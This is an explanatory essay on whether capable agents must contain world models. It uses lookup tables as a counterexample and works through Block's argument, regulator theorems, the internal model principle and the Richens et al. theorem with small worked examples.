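# Lookup tables and memorization as counterexamples to the claim that capable agents need world models

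## The claim that good performance requires a world model, and the table that challenges it

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a representation of an environment that can be used to predict what will happen next, especially what an action will lead to. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. It can plan with a world model by trying out actions in the model, comparing the predicted results, and carrying out the best action. Researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent needs a world model to perform well. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents that sense and react without explicitly representing their surroundings.

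Several theorems support the claim that capable agents need world models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They assumed nothing about the agent's architecture or training. Older results in control theory established only that a designer can get the best behaviour by using a model, as Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Those results leave open whether another design would do as well without one. A necessity theorem proves that a stated quality of performance implies a stated kind of model or internal structure.

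The standard objection to necessity theorems uses a lookup table that pairs every situation the agent could face with the best action there, however that action was worked out. A program that looks up its situation and takes the listed action will do exactly as well as the best planner, since it takes the same actions. Yet it plans nothing, and no part of it seems to predict anything. If the table performs perfectly, then good performance cannot by itself require a model. Either the theorems are wrong, or "model" has a weaker meaning in them than their titles suggest.

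Much depends on what "world model" means. Zhu (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*: people apply it to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together. On some views, even a rule for choosing actions implicitly contains a model.

### Two small worlds, and the terms they illustrate

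Consider a machine with a lamp, a button and a lever. When the lamp is off, pressing the button turns it on with probability 0.7, and the lever does nothing. When the lamp is on, the lever turns it off, and the button does nothing.

The *state* of an environment is its condition at a given moment, including everything that affects what can happen next. Here the state is whether the lamp is on or off. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. For the lamp machine it has four lines, one for each pair of state and action. Three of them have a certain outcome, and the fourth has the 0.7 probability.

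A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to an action. If the goal is to light a lamp as soon as possible, "always press the button" is an optimal policy, even if the button works only one time in a hundred. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes a stated goal as input, so one policy can serve many goals. The goal might be to put the lamp out, or to win a bet of a kind that Nayebi uses. In this bet, the agent will try the button ten times and must commit beforehand to either "at most five successes" or "more than five". If each press works with probability 0.7, "more than five" is correct with probability 0.85.

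*Regret* measures how far a policy's performance falls short of the best possible. Nayebi expresses it as one minus the ratio of the policy's chance of success to the best achievable chance. An agent that bets on "more than five" has zero regret. One that bets the other way wins with probability 0.15, so its regret is 1 − 0.15/0.85, or 0.82. Tossing a coin to choose the bet gives a regret of 0.41.

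The other small world is *addition modulo 113*. One adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can check a system on every one. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on 30 percent of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested them on the rest.

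A *lookup table* is a program that stores each input with its output and answers by finding the matching entry. A table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 rows. *Description length* is the number of bits it takes to write a program or policy down. A number up to 112 takes seven bits, so a row with two inputs and an output takes 21, and the whole table takes about 268,000 bits, or 34 kilobytes. A program that adds the two inputs and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more gives the same answers as the table on all 12,769 questions, and it fits on one line.

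### Where the objection comes from

The table first became well known through a philosophical argument about intelligence that did not involve world models. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge who questions it by teletype cannot tell it from a person. Because human judges are gullible, he first strengthened the idea by removing the judge and defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that uses the table to do this.

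Suppose the test lasts an hour. A person can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though vast. A large, clever and well-funded team goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's side makes sense throughout. To keep the personality consistent, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record these conversations on tape. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. In a tidier version, the team stores a tree with one sensible reply to each thing the judge might say, followed by branches for each thing the judge might say next.

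This machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. He thought the argument applied beyond typed conversation. Sense organs with finite resolution can deliver only finitely many different streams of stimuli in a given time, so programmers could in principle catalogue those too and build a robot that acts in every situation as a person would. His argument required only that the machine be logically possible, so the objection about its size did not much trouble him.

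Block admits that he can say little about what the machine lacks. He says its information processing is not "rich" enough, and that richness perhaps has something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The dispute rests on intuitions about the word "intelligent". Those intuitions settle little about world models, but one can often calculate whether a table holds information about an environment.

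Russell and Norvig (1995) treat the lookup table as an engineering proposal. Their chapter *Intelligent Agents*, in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, begins its catalogue of agent designs with the "table-driven agent", which stores everything it has perceived so far, looks up that whole sequence in a table, and performs the action listed there. They call the proposal doomed. A table for chess alone would need about 35^100 entries, the designer would take far too long to fill it in, the agent would be lost if the environment changed unexpectedly, and an agent that tried to learn the entries itself would never finish. But they concede that the table-driven agent "does do what we want", and they add that declaring it incapable of intelligence is not enough, because the point is to understand why an agent that reasons can do better. Pollett (2022), in lecture notes that present the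 same agent, describes the task of AI as getting rational behaviour "from a smallish program rather than a vast table".

Lookup tables are now discussed in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to define mathematically what an agent is. One of its open questions is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, works from the conjecture that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small set of states very likely has an internal world model and a search process. Thomas Kwa had already offered $5,000 for a precise statement of the theorem with a proof or disproof.

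Wentworth requires the search process and the world model to be real subsystems, each interacting with the rest of the agent only through a narrow interface. The search process takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan. The world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries, though he leaves the form of those queries wide open. He gives no credit to proofs of "behavioral equivalence", including the good regulator theorem of 1970, which its authors took to mean that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it. Such proofs show at most that an agent acts as if it had a model, which is also true of a table that copies the agent.

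The table does not refute Wentworth's conjecture, because he asks only for a conclusion that holds with probability approaching one as systems grow larger or selection pressure grows stronger. One conceivable table shows that a capable system need not have a world model, but such a system could still be very likely to have one if real training or evolution would hardly ever produce a table. Anyone who uses the table against the conjecture therefore has to explain how it would come to exist.

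Later researchers treat the table as a case they need to rule out. Harwood (2025) reports in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* that it often comes up as a counterexample in their discussions. Altair (2024) writes in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that any policy that performs well could have a table version, which in some sense has no structure. Altair adds that proving that some policy performs robustly well without agent structure would be as exciting as proving the opposite.

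### What it can mean for an agent to have a model

People who say that an agent has a world model may be making any of three claims, and the table fares differently under each.

The claim may mean that the agent has an *encoded model*, meaning that its policy contains information from which someone could compute the transition function, whether or not the agent uses it. Richens and colleagues prove this version. They define a world model as any approximation of the transition function with bounded error, and they recover it by giving the policy a series of either-or goals and recording which option it pursues. They state that the theorem does not establish that the agent uses the model, for planning or for anything else.

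A table is one way of writing down a policy, so under this meaning it can have an encoded model too, depending on what its rows contain. In the lamp machine example, a table only for lighting the lamp has "press" in every row, and nobody could work out the 0.7 from it. A table that also covers bets contains more information. If the row for ten tries and a threshold of five reads "more than five", and the table is a good one, then the button must work more than about 55 percent of the time, since otherwise the opposite bet would be better. Rows for other bets narrow the range further. So a table that meets the theorem's standard of performance has an encoded model, like any other policy that meets it, and is not a counterexample.

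The claim may instead be that the agent has an *explicit model*, an identifiable internal part that predicts the environment and is used by the agent to choose its actions. Wentworth's subsystem with an interface is a demanding version. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a milder test for neural networks in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* A simple function must be able to extract a simplified representation of the world from some intermediate stage of the computation. The representation only has to cover the present state, and they leave the effects of actions to future work.

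A table of actions has no part that predicts anything, so it is a counterexample to the claim that good performance implies an explicit model. A commenter under Wentworth's post sketched another, an agent that starts with some plan and then repeatedly draws candidate world models, scores each by how well it does as a model, and adjusts the plan a little for each candidate, in proportion to its score. The commenter argued that this agent eventually reaches the same plan as one that first settles what the world is like and then plans, although it takes more computation. Its memory never holds a model that represents its overall beliefs. If that is right, programs that are nothing like tables can also lack explicit models.

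Finally, people may mean that the agent is a *compact program*, which computes its answers from something much shorter than a list of them. Being compact is different from having an explicit model, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. They imagine a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves so far, and they find it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. But an accurate list of what follows from each move is a world model by Richens and colleagues' definition, and an agent could plan with it. The two groups disagree about this program because Li and colleagues care how it makes its predictions, while Richens and colleagues care only whether the predictions are accurate.

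Compactness comes in degrees, and some readers of Harwood's post doubted that the line between a table and a calculation means much. One said that calculating a function is only having a very good compression of its table. Harwood replied that each row of a table stands for an identifiable input and output, while a program that adds has no such rows. He accepts that there are hybrids, such as a program that calculates a number's last digit and then looks up the square of that digit in a list of ten. That program uses a table, but it still captures something true about the function and gives correct answers for numbers nobody has tried.

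The table fails this standard by definition, since it is the list. The open question is whether anything prevents a successful agent from being a table. The candidates are limits on how much the agent can store and on how many cases it sees. Altair proposes to exclude tables by capping the description length of policies, because a table is in some sense the longest description of a behaviour. But a policy can fit under the cap without having a model. In Altair's own example, "stay against the left wall" gets an agent to the end of any maze without loops, and it is about as short as a policy can be.

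## Theorems about regulators, and why a table passes them

The claim that control requires a model goes back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that anyone who builds a successful regulator thereby builds a model, even unintentionally. A regulator is a device or creature that keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby thought their result would provide the basis for a theoretical neurology, because a brain regulates the conditions for its owner's survival.

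### What Conant and Ashby proved

Their proof uses three variables. S is the state of the system, which varies at random with fixed probabilities. R is the regulator's action. Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. A regulator is defined by the probability of each action in each state.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is defined as H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and it is zero when a single outcome is certain. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator is a deterministic function of S, so it always takes the same action in the same state.

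Take a thermostat that faces cold, mild or hot weather, each with probability one third. It can heat the room, stay off or run a fan, with these results:

| Weather | Heat | Off | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | chilly | chilly |
| Mild | stuffy | comfortable | comfortable |
| Hot | stuffy | stuffy | comfortable |

Suppose the thermostat heats or stays off with equal probability in cold weather, and otherwise takes an action that makes the room comfortable. The room is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and chilly with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. (The numbers come from an abstract example in Harwood's (2024) *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.) If the thermostat always heats in cold weather, the entropy falls to zero.

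The general proof works the same way. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it is not optimal, because shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which always lowers its entropy. So all the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and dropping all but one of them does not affect Z.

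In mild weather, for instance, a thermostat does equally well by staying off or running the fan, so one that chooses between them by coin toss is still optimal. Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily complex" and concede that they need not be models. The theorem therefore does not cover every good regulator, despite the paper's title.

The remaining regulator is a lookup table with three rows: heat when it is cold, stay off when it is mild, and run the fan when it is hot. The theorem's conclusion is that a mapping from states to actions describes the simplest optimal regulator. The table is such a mapping, so it is not a counterexample. But any such mapping counts as a "model" in this sense, so all 27 ways of filling in the three rows would be models of the weather, including those that heat the room on hot days.

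The table's rows need not even list different actions. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golfer on ground sloped so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The putter can point anywhere between 60 and 120 degrees, and the simplest regulator fixes it at some arbitrary angle, such as 63. That angle is a deterministic function of the hole's position, because a constant counts as a function of any variable, but it carries no information about the hole.

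Part of the trouble is that the proof gives the regulator the exact state as its input. *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model. The theorem becomes less trivial if the regulator instead receives some data X from which it could work out S, such as readings from a barometer and a thermometer. An optimal regulator with no needless variation then has to act the same way on all readings that imply the same weather. It behaves as if it first inferred the weather and then acted on that, but Wentworth stresses that it need not work that way internally. A table with a row for each reading qualifies, as long as the rows that imply the same weather list the same action.

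The strong reading of the theorem persists despite these criticisms. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, grants that regulation requires internal models and counts a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses a more demanding definition, under which a regulator contains a model of the world if the shortest possible description of the world becomes shorter once the regulator is known. A table can also meet that definition if its rows carry enough information about the world.

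### The internal model principle and the bicycle spring

In the 1970s, control theorists developed a stricter result, the internal model principle. It concerns a controller that has to counteract disturbances from the environment while controlling a system called the "plant". For an autopilot, the plant is the aircraft and the disturbances might be gusts of wind. The principle is roughly that a controller that cancels the disturbances perfectly must contain a copy of the process that generates them.

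Thobani examines a general version by the control theorist W. M. Wonham, which rests on four assumptions:

- The environment's state fixes the states of the controller and the plant.
- While regulation is perfect, one could work out the environment's starting state from the sequence of controller states.
- Regulation becomes perfect, at least in the long run.
- Once regulation is perfect, the controller runs by itself, because it responds only to errors and there are none left.

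Each state of the environment therefore corresponds to a different state of the controller, and the controller moves from state to state by its own rule. Under Wonham's principle, this counts as an internal model.

That is more than Conant and Ashby required, because the correspondence covers how the environment changes as well as its current state. A controller that stays in one state fails unless the environment does too. A table can still pass, as in the case of a heating timer with a list of 24 settings, one for each hour of a daily temperature cycle that never varies. Once an error signal has moved the timer to the right hour, it steps through the list on its own, and each row matches one stage of the cycle.

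Thobani's counterexample is a bicycle with front suspension riding over uneven ground, where each change in height is half the one before, until the changes become very small and the ground stays level. The environment is the terrain under the front wheel, the plant is the frame, and the controller is the suspension spring. Regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. The height of the ground determines the force on the spring, which determines the spring's length, so each height corresponds to a different length. Once the ground is level, no error signal reaches the spring. All four assumptions hold, and the spring has an internal model of the terrain in the principle's sense.

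Thobani denies that this is a real model, for two reasons. First, the spring does not use the correspondence to predict the terrain or to determine its own state; the ground pushes it into that state. Second, nobody could run the spring offline to find out what terrain lies ahead, because all its information comes from the ground at each moment.

One might amend the principle to require that the environment stop affecting the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani answers with a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The rock's radioactive emissions serve as a clock. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves, or drags it down to the seabed, where it stays. After that wave, the rock's position and clock are enough to tell whether the current wave is high or low, so the rock meets the amended requirement.

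Thobani adds that nobody could use the rock to forecast waves, since it would take an infinitely long list to sort its clock states into those that go with high waves and those that go with low ones. This seems not to hold for the version in Harwood's (2025) *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, where one need only know whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. Someone with a radiation meter could then forecast the waves quite well. Thobani's other complaint, that the rock itself does nothing with the information, is stronger.

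Thobani proposes that a system has a genuine model only if an agent uses some of the system's variables as predictions about the thing modelled, and this use helps explain the agent's success. The model may also need to be able to run offline, though Thobani would accept a limited ability to do so. This is close to requiring an explicit model, so a table of actions fails the test, but a table of each action's consequences would pass if an agent used it to plan.

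The principle's assumptions are also demanding. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues note in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) that a controller that must keep reacting to noise never runs by itself. They also find it hard to motivate the assumption that the environment's state determines everything else. When a reader of Harwood's explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, complained that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion, Harwood largely agreed and added that Wonham's substantive claim is that the assumptions hold in real control systems.

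### Wentworth's repair: a memory for tasks not yet known

Wentworth then proves a theorem that uses "model" in a stronger sense. He measures success by expected utility instead of entropy, which avoids rewarding a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit. (Harwood takes that example from Daniel Scholten.) The regulator first receives data X and keeps only a summary of it, M. A second input, Y, later determines its task, and it must choose its action based only on M and Y.

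The button on the lamp machine illustrates this. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of good buttons, which work with probability 0.7, and bad ones, which work with probability 0.3. S is the type of button the agent has. X is the record of three presses in order, so there are eight possible records. Y is a bet that the button is good, at odds the agent learns only after its record is gone.

The *posterior* is the probability distribution over S given X. Here it depends only on the number of successes. The probability that the button is good is 7 percent after no successes, 30 percent after one, 70 percent after two and 93 percent after three.

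Wentworth's proof has two halves. If two records lead to the same posterior, every bet has the same prospects after either, so the same choices are best. A memory that distinguished "success, success, failure" from "failure, success, success" would waste space. The memory must distinguish records that lead to different posteriors, provided at least one possible bet calls for a different choice. If the only possible bet is at even money, one bit is enough, because the agent should accept after two or three successes and decline otherwise. If the agent could also be offered a bet worth taking only when the button is more than 20 percent likely to be good, and another with a threshold of 80 percent, the memory needs four values, one for each posterior.

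So M takes the same value for two records exactly when their posteriors are the same. In that sense M is equivalent to the posterior, though the agent may encode it in any form. Wentworth lists four conditions for the result: the regulator decides optimally, information arrives in more than one stage, the regulator keeps no more information than optimal decisions require, and the later input can select from sufficiently varied tasks.

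The third condition, minimal storage, excludes a memory that holds X verbatim. An agent that remembers the full record of presses bets just as well. One can calculate the posterior from its memory, as one can from any copy of the data, so calling the memory a model would mean little. Only the minimal storage condition forces the agent to discard the order of the presses. The theorem assumes this condition, and whether limits on size impose it on real agents is a separate question.

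The theorem doesn't exclude tables either. The agent could use a table of eight rows to turn its record into a memory value, M, then look up M and the bet in a second table of twelve rows to choose an action. M would meet Wentworth's standard exactly, although the agent never calculates a probability. The theorem constrains which records M distinguishes, but not how the agent computes M or gets from M and Y to an action. Wentworth wrote in the comments that he was by then more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment as well as matching its input and output.

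A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that even "M stores the posterior" is too strong. If the four memory values are the letters A to D, one can't learn anything about the button from them without seeing which bets the agent accepts under each. Different systems can lead to the same M, and one can recover the posterior only from M together with the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues also use the agent's choices as evidence.

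*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* treats these theorems as mere corollaries of the general fact that the posterior is the smallest summary of data that preserves everything relevant to a later outcome. On this view, an agent needs to capture only what affects its utility, so the theorems are consistent with the success of model-free learning, in which an agent learns values or actions directly from experience. Wentworth evidently replied under the post, agreeing fully about the original theorem and partly about his own.

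### A model in the eye of an observer

Research on artificial life has produced many simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) acknowledge these cases in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* but prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model.

In their setting, the agent's internal state determines its action, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent's state updates. Everything is deterministic. The observer chooses a *good set* of combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty *regulating set* that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

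The observer can use the regulating set to attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state x, the observer takes it to believe that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in the set. Suppose someone who knows how the environment works starts from that belief, knows the agent's action and sees the next sensor reading. They can rule out some of those states and work out which states the environment could be in next. Virgo and colleagues prove that the belief the observer attributes to the agent in its next state always includes all of these possibilities. The agent's beliefs therefore change like those of a competent reasoner who may forget details, and they always imply that the agent is succeeding. Conversely, any agent that one can interpret in this way, with the real environment as its model, is a good regulator.

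The theorem needs very few assumptions, but the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. It has only one state, so the observer always attributes the same belief to it, that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set. A detective who follows up clues changes state with each one, and the observer attributes beliefs that narrow as the detective learns more.

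Virgo and colleagues hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. Another observer might draw the agent's boundary elsewhere, or choose a different goal or regulating set, and so attribute different beliefs. The choice is not arbitrary, because any interpretation depends on real patterns in the agent's behaviour. But the theorem does not identify a part of the agent that does any modelling.

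Lookup tables can fall at either end of the range from doorstop to detective. A table with the same action in every row needs only one internal state, like the doorstop. Russell and Norvig's table-driven agent is in a different state after every history. If its table never ran out and it always succeeded, an observer could credit it with beliefs that, after each history, rule out the environment states inconsistent with that history and no others. No detective could do better with the same evidence, yet the agent only adds the latest percept to its list and finds the matching row.

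## What a table must contain if it can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that must handle every goal in a large family, so a table for such an agent needs rows for all of those goals. Most regulator theorems instead concern an agent with a single job, whose table may record very little about its surroundings.

### What the theorem assumes and concludes

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always sees the current state and that its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. The lamp machine meets the conditions on the environment.

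A goal is a list of conditions to meet in order. Each condition requires certain states or actions to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also include alternative lists. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of conditions in its longest list.

The *failure rate*, δ, limits the agent's regret. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would succeed 90 percent of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

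From the policy of any such agent, one can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound on the model's error tightens as the goal depth n grows and loosens as the failure rate δ approaches one. But for any δ below one, a large enough n makes the error arbitrarily small. So even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must encode an accurate model if its success rate is at least a fixed fraction of the best policy's.

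### Recovering the 0.7 from rows that contain only actions

The proof uses either-or goals. For the lamp machine, such a goal might be to either press the button now and then have at most k successes in ten tries, or pull the lever now and then have more than k. A try is a press of the button while the lamp is off, and it succeeds if the lamp turns on. The first action only shows which result the agent is betting on, and the tries start after it.

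Each try adds two conditions to the goal. The agent must eventually press the button with the lamp off, and the lamp must be on (or still off) at the next step. The opening action adds one more condition, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. After each success, the agent must pull the lever to turn the lamp off before it can try again. It has no deadline and can always get back to the state it needs, so a competent agent is certain to complete its ten tries. Whether it wins depends only on its bet and on how often the button works.

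If the button works with probability 0.7, the chances are as follows.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best opening action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | lever |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | lever |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | lever |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | press |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | press |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.03 | press |

For thresholds from zero to three the best action is also the lever, and for ten it is the button. A lookup-table agent needs only the last column, which contains no probabilities. But the entries switch from "lever" to "press" at k = 7, because seven is the median number of successes in ten tries. Nayebi uses an estimator that subtracts 0.5 from the switching point and divides by the number of tries, which gives (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. With a hundred tries the entries switch at 70, and the estimate is 0.695.

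The entry for six is right only if the button works more than about 64.5 percent of the time, and the entry for seven only if it works less than about 74 percent, so a switch at seven places the probability between those values. With a hundred tries, the range narrows to about 69.4 to 70.4 percent. The rows of the table therefore record the probability, and adding rows for longer series of tries records it more precisely.

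Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The lamp machine has eight combinations and each needs eleven thresholds, so 88 rows are enough. The theorem's premise covers every goal up to depth n, but Richens and colleagues point out that their proof needs only this small subset of them.

These goals are long to write out, since ten tries can succeed and fail in 1,024 orders. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with two alternatives suffice, such as either an unbroken run of successes or one of failures. With the lamp machine's button, three successes in three tries (probability 0.34) are more likely than a failure in one try (0.30), but four in four tries (0.24) are less likely. The two rows for these bets are enough to put the button's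 probability of success between 0.68 and 0.72.

A table with some wrong entries can still record the probability. Suppose the failure rate is 0.5. With ten tries, a wrong entry gives a regret of 0.46 at k = 6 and 0.38 at k = 7, both of which the premise allows. A wrong entry at k = 5 or k = 8 gives a regret of about 0.82, which the premise rules out. The lowest k with "press" must therefore be 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. With a hundred tries, the possible estimates range only from 0.675 to 0.715.

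Rare events are easier to leave out. If an outcome has a probability of 1 percent, the best bet on ten tries is "at most k" for every threshold k, including zero. The same holds for any probability below about 6.7 percent, so these rows would be identical if the outcome never happened. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited goals need not learn such transitions.

### Tables with missing rows

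The table that only lights the lamp encodes nothing about the button's reliability, but it does not contradict the theorem, because its agent cannot pursue the other goals. Suppose the agent presses the button whenever the table has no row for a goal. Given the either-or goal with a threshold of zero, it would succeed only if the button failed ten times in a row. The probability of that is about six in a million, so the agent's regret would be almost one.

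A table offered as a counterexample needs correct rows for the either-or goals, because without them the agent fails at goals that the premise covers. But anyone can work out the transition function from those rows.

A table may also cover some actions thoroughly and ignore others. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the theorem for an agent that is competent at tasks using only certain actions, those that reliably have their intended effect in a given state. The agent's policy encodes a partial model that covers those actions but need not cover others. They also let the agent fail at some tasks, provided that its chance of failing at each is below a half and independent of its results on the others. This condition can allow scattered wrong entries in a table, but not a whole block of missing rows.

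The 88 rows also show that an encoded model may be of little use to the agent that has it. Someone could use them to calculate the best policy for any goal on the lamp machine, but an agent with only those rows cannot. If asked to light the lamp and put it out five times, it would find no matching row. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a few simple tasks could give an agent enough knowledge to generalize, in principle, to any task. The table does contain enough information for this, but the agent would also need a planner to use it.

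They grant that the theorem does not show that an agent uses its encoded model, but they also conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods. The theorem supports part of that conclusion. Any method that produces a general agent must get the information about the environment into the policy somehow, even if it leaves out an explicit model. But the theorem gives no reason to store that information as a model that predicts the next state rather than as a list of actions. The case for explicit models has to rest on other advantages, such as needing less experience or being easier to inspect.

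### An agent that looks only one step ahead

The theorem's bound becomes useless for goals of depth one. To find out whether this is a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next action, but may not be optimal for longer goals. Their Theorem 2 states that the agent's policy puts no limits on any transition probability.

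Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the outcome it wants. If the lamp is off and the goal is to have it on at the next step, the right entry is "press", whether the button works 70 percent of the time or 1 percent. The proof uses environments in which every action has the same effects. Any entry is optimal in these environments, whatever the probabilities are, so they can't be inferred from the entry.

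The result is slightly narrower than it sounds, because the row still shows that pressing the button is at least as likely to light the lamp as pulling the lever, though it doesn't give either probability. Someone who already knew that the lever worked 40 percent of the time could conclude that the button worked at least that often. But the one-step agent has no row in which it must weigh one outcome of an action against another outcome of the same action. The either-or goals force that comparison because the agent has to commit before it tries the button.

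### What the experiment tested

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, or on average 5 to 100 tries of each action in each state. The researchers then queried the agents with goals that compared runs of successes with runs of failures, similar to those Cifuentes later analysed.

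The agents did not meet the theorem's premise, since at every level of experience they failed completely at some goals. The recovery still worked because their average regret was low. With goals of depth 10, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.171 on average for the least experienced agents and by 0.066 for the most experienced. At depth 100, the errors were 0.156 and 0.032. Increasing the depth to 600 made almost no further difference, presumably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' mistakes about the environment.

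The experiment tested only whether the method can recover a model from behaviour. It could not show whether an agent built without a model would end up encoding one, because each of these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it. A table would have worked equally well in the test, since the method has access only to the policy. If the researchers had copied an agent's answers into a table and deleted the agent, they would have recovered the same probabilities from the table, including the deleted model's mistakes.

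### Low regret on average

A single wrong row can make the bound in Theorem 1 almost uninformative. Suppose someone copying the ten-try table writes "press" by mistake in the row for k = 2. The agent then bets on at most two successes, which has a probability of 0.0016, so its regret on that goal is above 0.99. The recovery method in the proof also fails, because it uses the lowest threshold at which the agent presses, which is now two, and returns an estimate of 0.15.

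Nayebi replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret across the either-or goals. His estimator adds up the probabilities that the agent bets on "more than k" over all thresholds k, subtracts a half, and divides by the number of tries. For a table, this means counting the "lever" entries instead of looking for the first "press". The misprinted table has six "lever" entries, so the estimate is 0.55. This is worse than 0.65, but the misprint lowers the estimate by only 0.1.

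The proof starts from what a wrong bet costs. Let m be the distance between a bet's chance of winning and one half, and let w be the probability that the agent chooses the worse side. Its regret is then

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For the wrong bet at k = 5, m is 0.35 and w is 1, which gives the regret of 0.82 found earlier. An agent with low average regret can therefore rarely be wrong about lopsided bets. It can be wrong about nearly even bets, but the number of thresholds that produce them grows only with the square root of the number of tries, so these bets make up a shrinking share of the rows. The average error in the recovered probabilities is at most the sum of three parts: one that shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, one proportional to the average regret, and a smaller remainder.

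A guarantee about averages can hold even if a table is useless for some transitions. The environment in the experiment has 2,000 transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Useless rows for twenty of them would raise average regret by at most 0.01. The table's encoded model would still be accurate by Nayebi's standard, but an agent that depended on one of those twenty transitions could fail badly.

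Nayebi's version also covers policies that choose at random, so a row may contain probabilities instead of a single action. A table can therefore do moderately well without recording anything about the environment. If every row for an either-or goal reads "toss a coin", the agent wins each bet half the time. No policy can win more than 100% of the time, so the agent's regret on these goals never exceeds 0.5. Cifuentes allows random policies but keeps the limit on every goal, and so has to assume a failure rate below one half. Below that rate, randomizing can make the recovered model less accurate but cannot completely hide the environment's probabilities.

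Even a complete table leaves some facts about its environment undetermined. Suppose a different lamp machine tosses a hidden coin at each step. In one version, heads lights the lamp whatever the agent does. In another, heads lights it if the agent pulls the lever, and tails lights it if the agent presses the button. Either action lights the lamp half the time in both versions, so the same tables are optimal for both. But if the agent pulls the lever and the lamp comes on, pressing the button would also have lit it in the first version and would not have in the second. Nayebi uses an example of this form to prove that low regret does not, in general, force a policy to encode what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise.

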